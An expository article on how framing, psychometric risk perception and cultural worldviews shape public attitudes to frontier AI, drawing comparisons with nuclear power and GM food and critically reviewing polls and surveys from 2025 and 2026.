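# Cultural framing and public reception of frontier AI risks

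## Frames, risk perception and what polls can show

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The dangers people associate with these systems range from chatbots that harm teenagers to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity or permanently disempowers it. Risk perception is how dangerous people judge something to be, which often differs from its measured danger. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have studied this difference for about half a century, with nuclear power and food biotechnology among their main cases.

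Most people cannot inspect an AI model, a reactor or a modified seed themselves. They hear about these technologies from journalists, companies, campaigners and neighbours, who also tell them what the dangers are and who is to blame. Genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from crops or animals whose genes scientists altered with laboratory techniques, was the subject of a long public fight over such claims, and is a well-documented case to compare with AI.

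### What a frame is

Communication researchers call a way of presenting an issue a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as picking out some aspects of an issue and making them prominent, so that the audience comes away with a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news about foreign countries. Reporters treated certain civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side. An article need not include all four elements, and many of its sentences include none.

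What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. According to Entman, American politicians and journalists argued before the 1991 Gulf War over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Hardly anyone in that debate proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A diligent newspaper reader would have followed a real disagreement without coming across that option.

Readers don't necessarily adopt the frames they find in newspapers. Entman points out that they can remember a point mentioned once in an obscure place if it fits their existing ideas, and miss a heavily repeated one if it doesn't. Counting frames in the press therefore measures only press coverage, and finding out what the public thinks takes separate evidence.

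### Same facts, different words

The word "framing" has two rather different meanings, and the most famous experiment on framing concerns the one that matters less for public controversies. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose A. Another group of 155 read that Program C would let 400 people die, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although A and C have the same outcome, with 200 people living and 400 dying.

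Tversky and Kahneman argue that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Similarly, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so a gamble that might avoid all the deaths looks attractive. They found the same reversal in preferences among university faculty and physicians, so lack of education does not explain it.

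This is framing by equivalent wording. The options are logically the same, so anyone whose choice changes with the wording has made a kind of mistake. The experiment needs exact numbers, and its instructions told students to assume that the scientific estimates were exact, but nobody has exact estimates of extinction risk.

Public arguments nearly always involve framing by emphasis, where speakers stress different but real considerations. Entman cites work by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock on attitudes to AIDS. Most people supported the rights of those with the disease when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Someone who leans both ways has not contradicted themselves as the students did, because liberty and public health do conflict and the question brought one of them to mind. Entman treats Tversky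 and Kahneman's disease problem as if it proved his claims about political news. It seems safer to say that the problem showed how much wording can do in a tightly controlled case, and that the strength of emphasis in a real controversy has to be measured by studying real controversies.

A technology's name can affect what people associate with it. *The Science-Information Climate*, the National Academies' record of an American workshop on genetically modified organisms, describes research by William Hallman of Rutgers University, who asked people what first came to mind when they heard various names for the technology. "Agricultural biotechnology" drew the most neutral responses, mostly stock images of scientists, while "genetic engineering" and "genetic modification" drew words like "mutant", "monster" and "nasty". Dominique Brossard, a communication researcher at the same workshop, concluded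 that "there is no unframed information".

### How frames compete: nuclear power

Laboratory studies are too short to show how framing develops over a controversy that lasts decades. Gamson and Modigliani's *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989) is the standard work on that longer view. It traces how rival "packages" developed in television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 onward. A package is a frame together with the metaphors, catchphrases and images that convey it. The study treats media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems in which people make sense of an issue, each somewhat independent of the other.

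Big Think's *Going Nuclear* traces how the framing of nuclear power changed in the United States. In the 1950s and 1960s the leading frame was progress, the promise that nuclear power would bring cheap energy and a better life. That changed in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By then journalists already had two critical frames, one about public accountability, which focused on companies and regulators who answered to nobody, and one about runaway technology that its makers could no longer control. *Time* put an ominous picture of the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters then looked for and found construction flaws and bad management at other plants. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened both frames. Nuclear power's advocates made headway again only from 2001, under the Bush administration, by talking about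 energy independence.

Gamson and Modigliani's survey evidence counts against the view that accidents drive opinion and frames merely follow. Support for nuclear power was already falling before Three Mile Island, and it rebounded after bursts of bad publicity died away. People already have some way of understanding an accident when it happens, which helps to explain why reporters could read Three Mile Island as a symptom of a wider problem. The study's design can't show how much the coverage changed opinion and how much opinion changed the coverage, since both changed over the same years.

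In their account, a package does well when it fits wider cultural themes, organised sponsors promote it and it suits journalists' working habits. These conditions have little to do with whether it is true. Opponents also revise their case over time. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a later thesis that borrows their method, divides 34 years of anti-nuclear rhetoric into four successive packages: Pandora's Box, Mirage, Devil's Bargain and Mirage Two. It also describes rhetoric that the media did not report, so a study of news coverage alone will miss some of the opposition.

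### Four frames for a dangerous technology

Four frames cover most of the stories that people tell about the dangers of GM food and AI.

The health frame presents a technology as a danger to bodies, minds or children. People who use this frame usually want testing, warnings or age limits.

The nature frame presents a technology as a violation of the natural order or as harmful to the environment. One person may object that nobody should make the technology at all, and another that making it drains a river.

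In the class frame, the technology benefits the powerful and harms everyone else. The culprits are owners and investors, and the remedies redistribute money or bargaining power.

In the control frame, others impose the technology without consent, or nobody can steer or stop it. The remedy may be a vote, a licence or a halt, depending on which the speaker means.

These four frames are coarser than the categories communication scholars use. Nisbet and Scheufele, in *A typology of frames specific to science-related issues*, list social progress, economic development, morality, scientific uncertainty and "Pandora's box", among others. Several of those can serve either side. For example, a speaker can invoke economic development to praise a technology's market benefits or to warn of its market risks. The four frames are also all accusations, but supporters of a technology use frames too, such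 as the progress frame that supporters of nuclear power used for two decades.

Suppose a company builds a large data centre outside a small town to train a stronger AI model. A local paediatrician writes to the newspaper about the gas turbines that will power it, arguing that the exhaust will reach a primary school, that the company chose turbines because they were quick to install, that it is wrong to risk children's health, and that the state should insist on cleaner power. This is a health frame with all four of Entman's parts. The paediatrician could just as easily have written about the model itself and how late-night conversations with it will affect teenagers.

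The angling club objects that the cooling system will draw down the river in August. One of its members also says that people have no business building a mind. Both complaints belong to the nature frame, but a water-recycling plant would resolve only the club's.

A union organiser says that residents will pay for the new power lines through their bills, that the finished model will do the work of the accounts office on the high street, and that the profits will go to shareholders in another state. The organiser wants the company to pay its own grid costs and to bargain with the people whose jobs are at stake.

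At the council meeting, a resident complains that officials signed the agreement before anyone in town had heard of it. An AI researcher then says that the company itself cannot predict what the stronger model will be able to do or guarantee that it will follow instructions, and asks for a limit on training until somebody can. Both are using the control frame, but a fair vote could change the resident's mind and not the researcher's, because the town's consent would not make the system controllable.

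All of these people could be right about the facts, and the company could fully answer one of them without addressing the others' concerns. The paediatrician's letter about exhaust would still be valid if the model turned out to be useless, but the organiser's and the researcher's concerns depend on the model being powerful.

### Reading a poll about AI

Pollsters can measure both attitude, which is what people think of an issue when asked, and salience, which is how high the issue ranks among the things they care about. The two are easily confused, but a question about attitude gives almost no information about salience. A person can tell an interviewer that AI worries them and then vote based on rents and petrol prices. Measuring salience takes a different question, such as an open one about the most important problem facing the country, or a list of issues to rank.

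The way a pollster finds respondents also matters. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of taking part. An opt-in panel consists of whoever signs up. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an example. In an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The Pew Research Center put the same question to a probability-based panel and got 3%.

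Poll results also depend on how a question is asked and what people hear before they answer it. The National Academies' workshop record includes a small study from Key West, Florida. In January 2013, Jason Delborne and colleagues went door to door there, explained a plan to release genetically engineered mosquitoes to fight dengue fever, and asked residents what they thought of it. They counted 60% in favour, 23% against and 17% neutral. Delborne warned against relying on the figures, because they depended on who was at home, what the interviewers had told them and what they were asked. Entman goes further and thinks that if three ways of framing a question draw 40%, 50% and 60% approval, it is futile to look for the public's real opinion among them.

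The polling evidence on AI is better than that, at least for the broadest question. Writing for Our World in Data in November 2026, Roser excluded all opt-in polls and compared five American surveys with probability samples, each of which asked about AI differently.

| Survey | Fieldwork in 2026 | Adults | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | telephone | 55% expect more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
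| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | online panel | more negative than positive; 9% positive |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | online panel | more negative than positive |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | online panel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% in the middle |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | online panel | more negative than positive; 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

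Negative views outnumber positive ones in every poll. Sampling error can't explain the gaps. A simple random sample of 1,397 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, somewhat more after weighting, and Quinnipiac's gap is 21 points.

The size of the lead is much less certain, probably in large part because of the middle answer. Pew's respondents could say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. In Quinnipiac's poll, 89% chose one of the two opposed answers. The negative share is similar in both polls, at 52% and 55%, but the positive share is 9% in Pew's and 34% in Quinnipiac's. Pessimists therefore outnumber optimists by almost six to one in the first poll and by about three to two in the second. Most likely, many Americans see some good in AI without being keen on it, and they choose the middle answer when there is one. The comparison isn't a clean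 test, since Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, three months apart and by different methods. A clean test would require offering the middle answer to a random half of one sample.

Pew has asked its question since 2021, when the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. The early version used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, so its results are not perfectly comparable with later ones. But the answer options were the same, and the different introduction is unlikely to explain a change that large.

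Roser also reports a Quinnipiac question from September 2026 about whether future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those asked, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and Roser concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That conclusion seems a little strong, because the interviewer brought up human survival and some of the "somewhat concerned" may not have thought about it before being asked. The 38% who were very concerned are better evidence of that belief.

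In 2026 about half of American adults were more worried than hopeful about AI, with Democrats somewhat more worried than Republicans, and few were enthusiastic. Opinion in other countries may well differ. The five questions in Roser's comparison also measure people's attitudes, but not how important the issue is to them or why they are concerned. The paediatrician, the angler, the organiser and the researcher would all have told Pew that they were more concerned than excited. Learning which story moves people takes other evidence, including experiments that show different messages to randomly chosen groups.

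## Why some risks are feared more than others

People fear some dangers far out of proportion to the number of deaths they cause. Cars kill many more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels like the greater threat. In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, began studying these differences by asking people to rate hazards on numerical scales. Researchers call this the psychometric approach, and much of the work on public fear of AI still uses it.

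### From ratings to a map

The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed working out acceptable levels of risk from economic data, which record the risks people already put up with. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues instead asked people directly. In a study they published in 1978, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the existing risks were too high.

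They also rated each hazard on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is immediate, whether the people exposed understand the risk, whether scientists understand it, how much people can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and whether a mishap would be fatal.

Averaging the answers gives a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each quality. Many of the columns rise and fall together. A hazard that seems new, for example, tends also to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scores from which the whole table can be approximately rebuilt. With two scores, the model is:

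rating of a hazard on a quality ≈ (a × the hazard's first score) + (b × its second score)

The numbers a and b are called loadings, and each quality has its own pair. Suppose "fatal" has loadings of 0.9 and 0.1. A hazard two standard deviations above average on the first score and average on the second should then be 1.8 standard deviations above average for fatality. Researchers name each score by deciding what the qualities with high loadings on it have in common, so the names are a matter of interpretation.

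Slovic's review, *Perception of risk* (1987), made "dread" and "unfamiliarity" standard terms. People dread a risk when they see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. An unfamiliar risk, which researchers often call an "unknown risk", is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. The review mapped 81 hazards by their scores for dread and unfamiliarity. Car accidents were very familiar and near the middle for dread, while nuclear reactor accidents were at the high end of the dread scale. Years before GM food became a public controversy, DNA technology, as people then called genetic engineering, was close to the top for unfamiliarity but much less dreaded than a reactor accident.

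In the 1978 ratings, nuclear power was at or near the worst end of almost every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but the raters found them more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk was closely tied to dread and to how likely people thought a mishap was to be fatal. Experts who ranked the same list put motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth. The League members put nuclear power first and motor vehicles second, so they evidently knew that driving kills people. They seem to have meant more by "risk" than the expected number of deaths.

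The map shows the average reaction to each hazard, so it doesn't show how much people differ. A technology in the middle of the dread axis might make everyone mildly uneasy, or it might terrify half the public and leave the rest unconcerned. People's worldviews, meaning their settled preferences about how society should be ordered, explain some of these differences.

### Feeling and trust

The League members' ratings showed little systematic relationship between risk and benefit. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic reported an inverse relationship, in which people who thought a technology risky also tended to think it less beneficial. One might expect the opposite, since a society has little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. Researchers have since found the same inverse relationship for many technologies.

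The leading explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut. Instead of estimating risk and benefit separately, people judge both from affect, a quick overall feeling that something is good or bad. Slovic and several colleagues published experiments in 2000 that support this. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger when participants had to answer quickly and so had less time to reason. When participants read about only one side, such as the benefits of nuclear power, their judgments of the other side tended to shift too, although they had learned nothing about it.

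If that is right, a campaigner who talks only about a technology's dangers will also make it seem less useful, and a company that advertises only the benefits will make its product seem safer. But feeling may not explain the whole pattern. Some products really are both riskier and less useful than others, and a person who knows this will rate them that way without relying on feeling.

Trust matters because people who cannot check a technology's safety tend to judge the people in charge instead. One common explanation for the X-ray ratings is that patients usually trust the doctor who orders the scan and benefit from it directly. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) cites a meta-analysis of studies on task-specific AI systems, in which people with more trust and familiarity perceived less risk, while those with privacy concerns perceived more.

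Trust in an AI system's answers is different from trust in the businesses and government that manage it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. It also found that 76% thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. A more accurate chatbot might raise the first figure without much effect on the other two. These figures don't prove that distrust causes fear, since a general dislike of AI could produce both.

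### Where AI falls on the map

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For each hazard, the workers rated its overall risk from 1 to 7 and then rated nine qualities much like those used in 1978. Carbone and colleagues averaged five of these qualities into a dread score and four into an unfamiliarity score.

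| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar of the seven hazards. Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by their answers, and AI was the least familiar hazard in every group, including the one that rated its own cybersecurity skills highest. Carbone and colleagues therefore place AI in the corner of the map with high dread and high unfamiliarity. The unfamiliarity scores support this, but AI's dread score was only middling and lower than malware's.

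The workers rated AI as less risky than every other hazard except browsing the internet. Those who dreaded AI more tended to think it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. The correlation between AI's unfamiliarity and its perceived risk was practically zero (−0.05), so unfamiliarity alone did not make AI seem dangerous to these workers.

The questionnaire described generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT as one of the examples. Someone given that description might reasonably think AI is less risky than having a bank password stolen. If the questionnaire had asked about systems that could act without human direction, AI might have appeared elsewhere on the map. All the participants were Italian speakers who used digital tools at work and had signed up to a research platform, so the results may not hold for other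 people.

### How people weigh AI's risks and benefits

The survey by Brauner and colleagues covers a much wider range of possibilities. In a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany, each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

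They then used regression, which finds the equation that best predicts one rating from others. Averaged over respondents, a scenario's overall value depended on perceived risk with a coefficient of −0.504 and on perceived benefit with a coefficient of +0.710. If two scenarios have the same perceived benefit but one scores 10 points higher for risk, the equation predicts that its overall value will be about 5 points lower. An extra 10 points of benefit, with risk unchanged, adds about 7 points.

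Risk and benefit together account for 96.4% of the variation in value between scenarios. This figure is high partly because each scenario's score averages the answers of some 230 people, whose disagreements largely cancel out. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) averaged the German public's answers by person instead, and the share fell to 82%. It also surveyed 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) put the same 71 statements to small groups from Germany and China.

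| Group | What each data point is | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public (1,100) | a scenario | −0.504 | +0.710 | 96% |
| German public (1,100) | a person | −0.361 | +0.703 | 82% |
| AI experts (119) | a person | −0.195 | +0.623 | 55% |
| Small German sample (52) | a scenario | −0.337 | +0.715 | 84% |
| Small Chinese sample (60) | a scenario | −0.463 | +0.484 | 63% |

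Benefit has the larger weight in every row, though only slightly in the Chinese sample. This doesn't fit well with the idea that fear alone drives opinion about AI. People who see a clear use for AI seem willing to accept a fair amount of perceived risk.

Among the German public, people who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among the experts, at −0.30, as the affect heuristic predicts if experts have more knowledge to draw on and rely less on a general feeling. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) likewise found that people's views of AI's social risk and its social value were inversely related.

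The affect heuristic also makes the regressions harder to interpret. Everyone answered all the questions about a scenario together, so a single feeling about it could have shaped all the answers. The equation would fit very well whether this happened or people first estimated risk and benefit and then combined them into a verdict, as the word "weigh" suggests. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about risk or benefit and see what happens to the verdict.

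Brauner and colleagues found that experts rated AI scenarios more favourably than the public did, at −4 on average against −20. They emphasise that experts give risk less weight, but this explains very little of the gap. The equation fitted to the experts' ratings predicts −10 for someone neutral on both risk and benefit. Putting in the public's average ratings, 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, takes off about 7 points for risk and 3 for benefit, which gives −20, the same as the public's actual rating. Experts and laypeople differ mainly in how much risk and benefit they see in AI, and much less in how those perceptions affect their overall judgement.

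The Chinese participants gave the scenarios an average value of about +20, against −12 for the Germans. They also saw less risk and more benefit. Putting their risk and benefit ratings into the equation that predicts the Germans' value ratings gives about +4, so the differences in perceived risk and benefit account for roughly half the gap. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the Chinese government may explain some of the rest, since other studies have found that people who trust their government view AI more favourably. They did not measure this trust.

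These samples are too weak to support strong conclusions. The researchers recruited both through personal contacts, half of the participants were under 30, and only about a dozen people in each country rated any given scenario. Their conclusion that Germans give risk less weight than Chinese people do looks especially doubtful, because the weight of risk in the representative German sample was −0.504, slightly stronger than the Chinese figure of −0.463.

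The German public gave "AI destroys humanity" a risk score of 42, compared with 68 for misuse by criminals and 67 for AI supervision of private life. This is surprising if dread dominates how people judge risk. Respondents may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, although likelihood and risk were only weakly related across the 71 scenarios. They may also have answered hastily, since the typical respondent finished the survey in under ten minutes. They rated AI that makes valuable art for sale as less useful than AI that destroys humanity, which is hard to take at face value.

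### Lack of control

"AI can no longer be controlled by humans" scored 57 for risk, well above the destruction of humanity. Slovic's map places lack of control under dread, along with catastrophe and death, but researchers at the University at Buffalo have found that it does not always belong there. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examines how Americans rated the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVID-19 vaccines, the mpox outbreak and the mpox vaccines on nine standard qualities. The researchers ran a factor analysis on the ratings.

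Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and feelings of dread always grouped together, as did being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. So a person can object strongly to having something forced on them without expecting it to kill many people.

Carbone and colleagues calculated their dread score by averaging ratings of control, voluntariness, fatality, the number of people exposed and how terrifying the hazard is. AI's middling score of 4.39 could mean that the workers gave it middling ratings throughout, or that they found it hard to control and hard to avoid but unlikely to kill anyone. Carbone and colleagues report that a two-factor model fitted their data acceptably, but they publish only the combined scores.

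The control frame would gain most from a separate third factor, which would give people a reason to resist AI even if they don't believe in extinction risk and have never been harmed by a chatbot. But epidemics and vaccines are very different from AI, and only a study of AI ratings that keeps the control items separate could show whether the same split occurs.

### More use and more worry

People in the United States have so far become more afraid of AI as they have gotten used to it, whereas their fear should have eased if unfamiliarity makes a technology frightening. Quinnipiac University asked several of the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026.

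| Question | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Has used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Has never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (employed adults) | 21% | 30% |

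The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the larger changes are very unlikely to be chance. Some of the growth in pessimism came from people forming an opinion. The share with no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or good fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points.

The two trends need not involve the same people. New users may have grown calmer while people who avoid AI grew more alarmed, but two separate samples can't show whether this happened. In the poll, people who said they knew more about AI were more worried. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This fits poorly with the simple view that knowledge reassures people. Brauner and colleagues cite another study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more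 risk in AI, though they also cite research that links familiarity to greater trust.

One likely reason is that using a tool does not necessarily make people familiar with its dangers. People who drive every day learn a good deal about how cars crash, but those who ask a chatbot for recipes every day learn that it sometimes gets them wrong and very little about what AI will do to employment or whether its developers can control a much stronger system. AI also changes faster than most hazards on Slovic's map. In the same poll, 51% of Americans said it was developing faster than they had expected.

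The Italian results suggest another answer. If dread makes AI seem risky and unfamiliarity has almost no effect, then getting used to AI would not reassure people much. Worry could rise along with use if people came to see AI as more powerful or harder to avoid. Quinnipiac did not ask about those qualities, so its poll can't confirm this.

Excitement about AI, like strong concern, rose with claimed knowledge. Among people who said they knew a great deal, 44% were very or somewhat excited, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. A single good or bad feeling about AI would not easily produce this pattern. Many of those who claimed to know a great deal may think AI is powerful and expect both its benefits and its harms to be large.

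The pattern may be partly American. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which worry was the main response in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement was more common in India, Brazil and Nigeria.

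## How values and party loyalty divide people over a risk

People can hear the same facts about a reactor and still disagree about its safety. In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers that fit the kind of society they want and overlook others. On this view, which researchers call the cultural theory of risk, a dispute about pollution is partly a dispute about who should have power.

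### Grid, group and four ways of life

Douglas compared ways of living on two dimensions, group and grid. Group is the extent to which people live as members of a collective. People compete and look after themselves where group is weak, and depend on one another for much of what they do where it is strong. Grid is the extent to which rank and category decide what a person may do. Where grid is high, sex, age, office or family determines who gives the orders. Where it is low, none of these bars anyone from a role.

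Each combination produces a way of life with its own values and, according to *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024), its own view of nature.

| Way of life | Group | Grid | Main value | View of nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | strong | high | order | safe if experts and institutions manage it |
| Egalitarianism | strong | low | equality | fragile |
| Individualism | weak | low | freedom of choice | robust, and able to recover from shocks |
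| Fatalism | weak | high | acceptance of fate | unpredictable and beyond control |

Individualists tend to dismiss environmental dangers because taking them seriously would lead to restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists tend to dismiss them too, since anyone who claims that a factory is poisoning a river is also accusing the officials who approved it. Hierarchists worry more about people who break the rules. Egalitarians already see industry as a source of unfairness, so they find it easy to believe that industry does harm. Fatalists see little point in trying to reduce any risk.

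An egalitarian might take a high reading of turbine exhaust from a town's new data centre as proof of what happens when a company puts profit first, while an individualist might see it as an excuse to stop people building things.

Douglas and Wildavsky explained these patterns by arguing that people hold the beliefs that help their way of life survive. Many social scientists distrust that kind of explanation because it seems to imply that a group can put useful beliefs into its members' heads. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, keeps their prediction but looks for the cause in individual psychology. He and his collaborators call their approach cultural cognition.

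### Why people defend their group's view

Testing any of this requires a way to measure worldviews. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, wrote a separate scale for each way of life. Some people then scored high on both the hierarchist and the egalitarian scale, and the theory makes no definite prediction about them. Kahan's team instead uses two scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian, the team's term for "strong group". People rate how far they agree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". Their answers place each person at a single point on a map whose corners include hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians.

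Kahan leaves fatalists off this map and admits that he never understood how fatalism could be a way of life that people share. He fills their corner with someone like a cowboy in an American film, who resents outside interference but runs his ranch as a strict hierarchy.

The main mechanism is identity-protective cognition. People get friends, status and self-respect from the groups they belong to, and they can lose these by holding a belief the group rejects. So they tend, without noticing, to adjust their factual beliefs to match the group's.

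Kahan's best evidence comes from the "white male effect", the tendency of white American men to rate many risks lower than women and minorities do. If men are protecting an identity, the effect should be strongest among men whose standing depends on the activity that others call dangerous. In a national sample of 1,800 people, racial differences in the perception of environmental risks disappeared once Kahan's group controlled for worldviews, and gender differences disappeared once they controlled for the extreme scepticism of white men with hierarchical views. They found a similar pattern for the risks of owning guns.

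*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people disagree about climate change because they don't understand the science. If so, education could narrow the divide, and those who understand the science best should agree most. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, the cultural divide was instead widest among people with the greatest science literacy and reasoning ability. In the sample as a whole, ability had little relation to worry. The Project calculated that people who were less worried about the climate answered 12.6 of 22 test questions correctly on average, and those who were more worried answered 12.3. These averages hide the divide because greater ability went with less worry in one cultural group and more in the other.

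Kahan thinks this behaviour is rational for each person. One voter's mistake about the climate has practically no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends about it can harm that voter socially. Someone who reasons well is also better at finding arguments for the view their friends hold. The study is correlational, though, and people who know a lot of science may simply have a clearer idea of what their own side thinks.

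### The nanotechnology experiment

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes a December 2006 experiment on how information affects people who have not yet taken sides. The topic was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. More than 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it.

The researchers showed 1,862 American adults from an online panel a short, neutral description. About 1,500 gave their opinion straight away. The other 350 or so first read two more paragraphs. One listed benefits, such as stronger materials, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The other listed risks, including particles that might harm people who breathe them in and invisible devices that could spy on them. Both groups said whether the benefits slightly or greatly outweighed the risks, or the reverse.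 The table gives average answers on a four-point scale, where higher means more favourable.

| Group | Without the paragraphs | With the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |

The information made no difference on average because it made hierarchical individualists more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less favourable. Favourability fell as much among hierarchical communitarians as among egalitarian communitarians, so individualism seems to have mattered more here than hierarchy.

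The effect looks much larger in Kahan's account of the experiment. Without information, 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits were greater than the risks. With information, the figures were 86% and 23%, respectively. These percentages are predictions from a regression model. The averages in the table, which come directly from people's answers, moved by only 0.16 points. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. The experiment is decent evidence that balanced information can push people apart, but the 63-point gap probably exaggerates how far.

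A study of nanotechnology gives a reason to be careful with surveys of people who know a lot about a technology. Among participants who had already heard something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits were greater than its risks, compared with 47% of the others. Those who had heard of it were also less worried about nuclear power, GM food, mad cow disease and guns. Learning about nanotechnology can't make guns seem safer, so a general outlook probably led these people both to worry less and to read about new technology. The same could be true of Americans who say they know a great deal about AI.

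*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* appeared in a leading journal in 2009, but the expected public dispute over nanotechnology never happened.

### How much worldviews explain

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, thinks researchers have greatly oversold cultural theory. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, reports that in mostly European studies worldviews explained only about 5% of the differences between people's risk perceptions, or about 7% after correcting for imprecise scales. To check whether the scales worked better in the United States, where they were developed, he gave Dake's original questions to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Worldviews explained an average of 9.3% of the variation in how concerned they were about 36 social problems and 3.4% in their ratings of 51 risks, and he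 concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong".

Sjöberg could predict people's answers much better from their trust in officials, their general dissatisfaction and their tendency to rate all risks high or low than from their worldviews. Together, these three factors explained 48% of the variation in risk ratings, and adding worldviews raised the figure by less than one percentage point. But predicting one of a person's risk ratings from the average of the others mainly shows that some people worry more than others, without explaining why.

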